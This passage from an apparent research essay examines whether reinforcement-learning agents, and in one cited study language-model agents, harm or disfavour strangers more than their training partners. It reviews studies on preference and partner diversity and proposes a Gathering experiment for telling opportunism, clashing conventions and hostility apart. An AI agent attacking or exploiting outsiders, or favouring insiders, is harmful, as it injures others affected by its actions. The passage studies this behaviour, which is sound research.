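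The experimenter can also replay each pairing with the attacker's beam switched off to check whether attacking increases the attacker's reward. If the attacker gets more reward with the beam on, opportunism is a good explanation. If it gets less, opportunism is less likely, but the agent may have learned to attack where attacks increased its reward and carried the habit over to strangers, which would be a form of confusion. Raising the penalty for firing only during the test is useless if the agent can't observe the change, because its policy won't change.

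Language models can read new payoffs before each decision. The allocation tables in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* made the outsider lose two points, one point or half a point for each point the insider gained. An agent that cares only about the insider should shift its choices towards the insider equally far in all three tables. An agent that also cares about the total should shift less where the outsider loses two points, and one that wants outsiders to lose should shift most there. The agents favoured insiders in every table, so the size of the shifts is more informative about motive than their presence.

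### Training with varied preferences

Researchers can also change the training and see whether agents treat strangers differently afterwards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much agents cared about others. Each agent had a target for how reward should be split between itself and the rest of its group, written as an angle: 0° means everything for itself, 45° an equal split and 90° everything for the others. An agent maximises

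r − w · | target angle − arctan(others' average reward / own reward) |,

where r is its reward from the game and w sets how much the target matters.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. For each of two games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup, they trained 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target, and 80 mixed ones. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

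The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because uniform and mixed populations share only one average target, 45°. Uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while mixed ones had average targets of 15° to 75°. At 45°, mixed populations earned a total of 764 in HarvestPatch and uniform ones earned 666, a small difference relative to the mixed populations' standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, mixed populations did best at an average of 75°, where there was no uniform population for comparison.

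None of these agents met a stranger. McKee and colleagues did measure one kind of harm, taking the last apple in a patch, and found that agents with higher targets did this less in one population. They report no beam counts, although a beam hit in these games took 50 points from the agent it struck and 1 from the attacker. Selfish agents fired often early in training and then learned to stop.

These agents respond to the average reward of everyone else, so their preferences don't depend on whether the others are partners or strangers. Their concern for others would presumably extend to strangers, as it did when prosocial agents in Melting Pot raised the bots' returns.

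### Training with varied partners

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports cross-play in HarvestPatch, a game with a beam. The researchers trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents, with five runs of each size, and had one agent join five from another population. Larger populations behaved more diversely, but the visitor earned about the same whatever the size of its own population (F = 0.06, p = 1.0). Larger populations helped in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, where the skill rating rose from 751 for populations of one to 1145 for populations of 16.

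The HarvestPatch result covers only the visitor's reward, which might not change noticeably if the visitor tagged its hosts more or less often.

The same researchers also varied the number of maps used in training. HarvestPatch agents earned the most when they had trained on one map and joined a group trained on 10,000, and the least when they had trained on 10,000 and joined a group trained on one. Perhaps the broadly trained groups left more apples unpicked and the narrowly trained visitors took them, which would be a form of exploitation. Counting how often agents take the last apple in a patch with each type of partner would test this.

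Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, gave agents varied partners without training a larger population. The method saves copies of the agents' policies throughout training, sorts them by score and, in some episodes, fills every seat with copies of different quality. They tested it on six Melting Pot games with one bot scenario each, using three seeds, and report an average gain of about 402% over MAPPO, a standard method. Compared with drawing copies at random, sorting raised scores from 0.22 to 0.76 in Pure Coordination and from 9.78 to 10.56 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

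Qiu and colleagues measured only the tested agents' return, which can rise while the bots lose.

According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), researchers build varied pools of partners by saving agents at different stages of training, as Fictitious Co-Play does, by rewarding a population for behaving unpredictably on average, or by adding random bonuses so that agents form different habits. *PopGen* (2026) tests another method. In Overcooked, a more diverse pool raised the team's reward with unfamiliar partners, but the gains levelled off beyond four partners. The resulting agent served when its partner fetched onions and cooked when its partner served. But Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that partner diversity often fails to prepare agents reliably for strangers.

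One reason may be that the partners in a varied pool still have a common origin. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a test of four training methods, with ten independent runs of each. Every agent played 15 partners from each of four families, for a total of 96,000 episodes. Agents trained with two common kinds of varied pool did worse with partners made by a different procedure. Agents trained with partners with built-in cognitive limits didn't depend on the procedure in this way. With partners from families that neither group had trained with, these agents scored 27.5 points more than agents from ordinary joint training, but about the same as agents from the varied pools.

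*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reports that agents trained as a single pair on many layouts worked better with new partners than agents trained with many partners on one layout. Some of the trouble with strangers may therefore come from unfamiliar situations, though varying the layout would also keep agents from relying on conventions that work on only one layout. These recent studies measure reward in cooperative games, so they don't show how much agents would attack strangers.

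### If varied training removes the gap

Suppose agents trained with fixed partners tag those partners at a rate of 0.05 and strangers at 0.10, and training with varied partners makes the two rates equal. If both become 0.05, the agents have stopped doing extra harm to strangers, which could be because the training removed confusion, clashing conventions or learned hostility. If both become 0.10, the agents have stopped sparing their partners, which suggests that the original gap was favouritism. The gap is zero in both cases, so a study has to report both rates.

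Either result would make it less likely that the learning method always produces hostility to strangers. Agents might still learn favouritism in ordinary training, where they have a fixed partner to favour. Varied training removes that partner, so it can't rule this out. A gap that remains after varied training would also be weak evidence of hostility, since the training pool may not have included the stranger's convention.

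### An experiment to fill the missing comparison

Two-player Gathering with scarce apples and a 25-step removal would be enough for a first direct comparison. The experimenter trains 48 ordinary pairs from different seeds and groups these runs into 24 independent blocks of two. For each block, one additional run trains six baseline agents that change partners every episode. All agents look alike and have networks with memory.

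Each ordinary agent plays 1,000 episodes with each of four partners, half of them starting with both players in beam range:

- its training partner
- an agent from the other run in its block
- a bot that gathers apples and never fires
- an inert bot

The baseline agents play the agents from both runs in their block. The software logs every shot, hit and tag, which player approached the other, whether the target was in range, the apples each player took, and both players' returns. It also marks first strikes, using the 50-step rule. The stranger and partner pairings run again with the tested agent's beam switched off, and again with handovers between partner and stranger. Finally, copies of the stranger pairs train together for 4,000 more episodes, a tenth of the original training, while the software keeps logging.

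The main measure is the gap in first strikes per opportunity, with one value per block. The experimenter fixes the rule in advance. If the 95% confidence interval lies above zero, there is a gap. If the 90% interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03, any gap is too small to matter. Otherwise, the result is undecided. Chen used a similar test, with a margin of one point out of ten, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

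If trained agents harm strangers more than their training partners, researchers can use the follow-up results to tell whether clashing conventions or hostility to strangers explains the gap, after applying the kind of correction for multiple tests that Del Giudice and colleagues used.

| Strange opening raises attacks | Attacks on strangers pay | Gap after extra training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
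| Yes | No | Remains | Disposition |
| No | Yes | Either | Opportunism |
| No | No | Closes | Clashing conventions or confusion |
| Any other combination | | | Undecided |

To conclude that agents are hostile to strangers, we would also need to see them fire first at the gathering bot more often than at their training partners, since that bot never provokes them. If the results instead point to clashing conventions or confusion, the next test would be the two Coin Games with a beam.

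The baseline agents face the same targets, so comparing their attack rates with those of the ordinary agents shows whether the ordinary agents favour their training partners, are hostile to strangers, or both.
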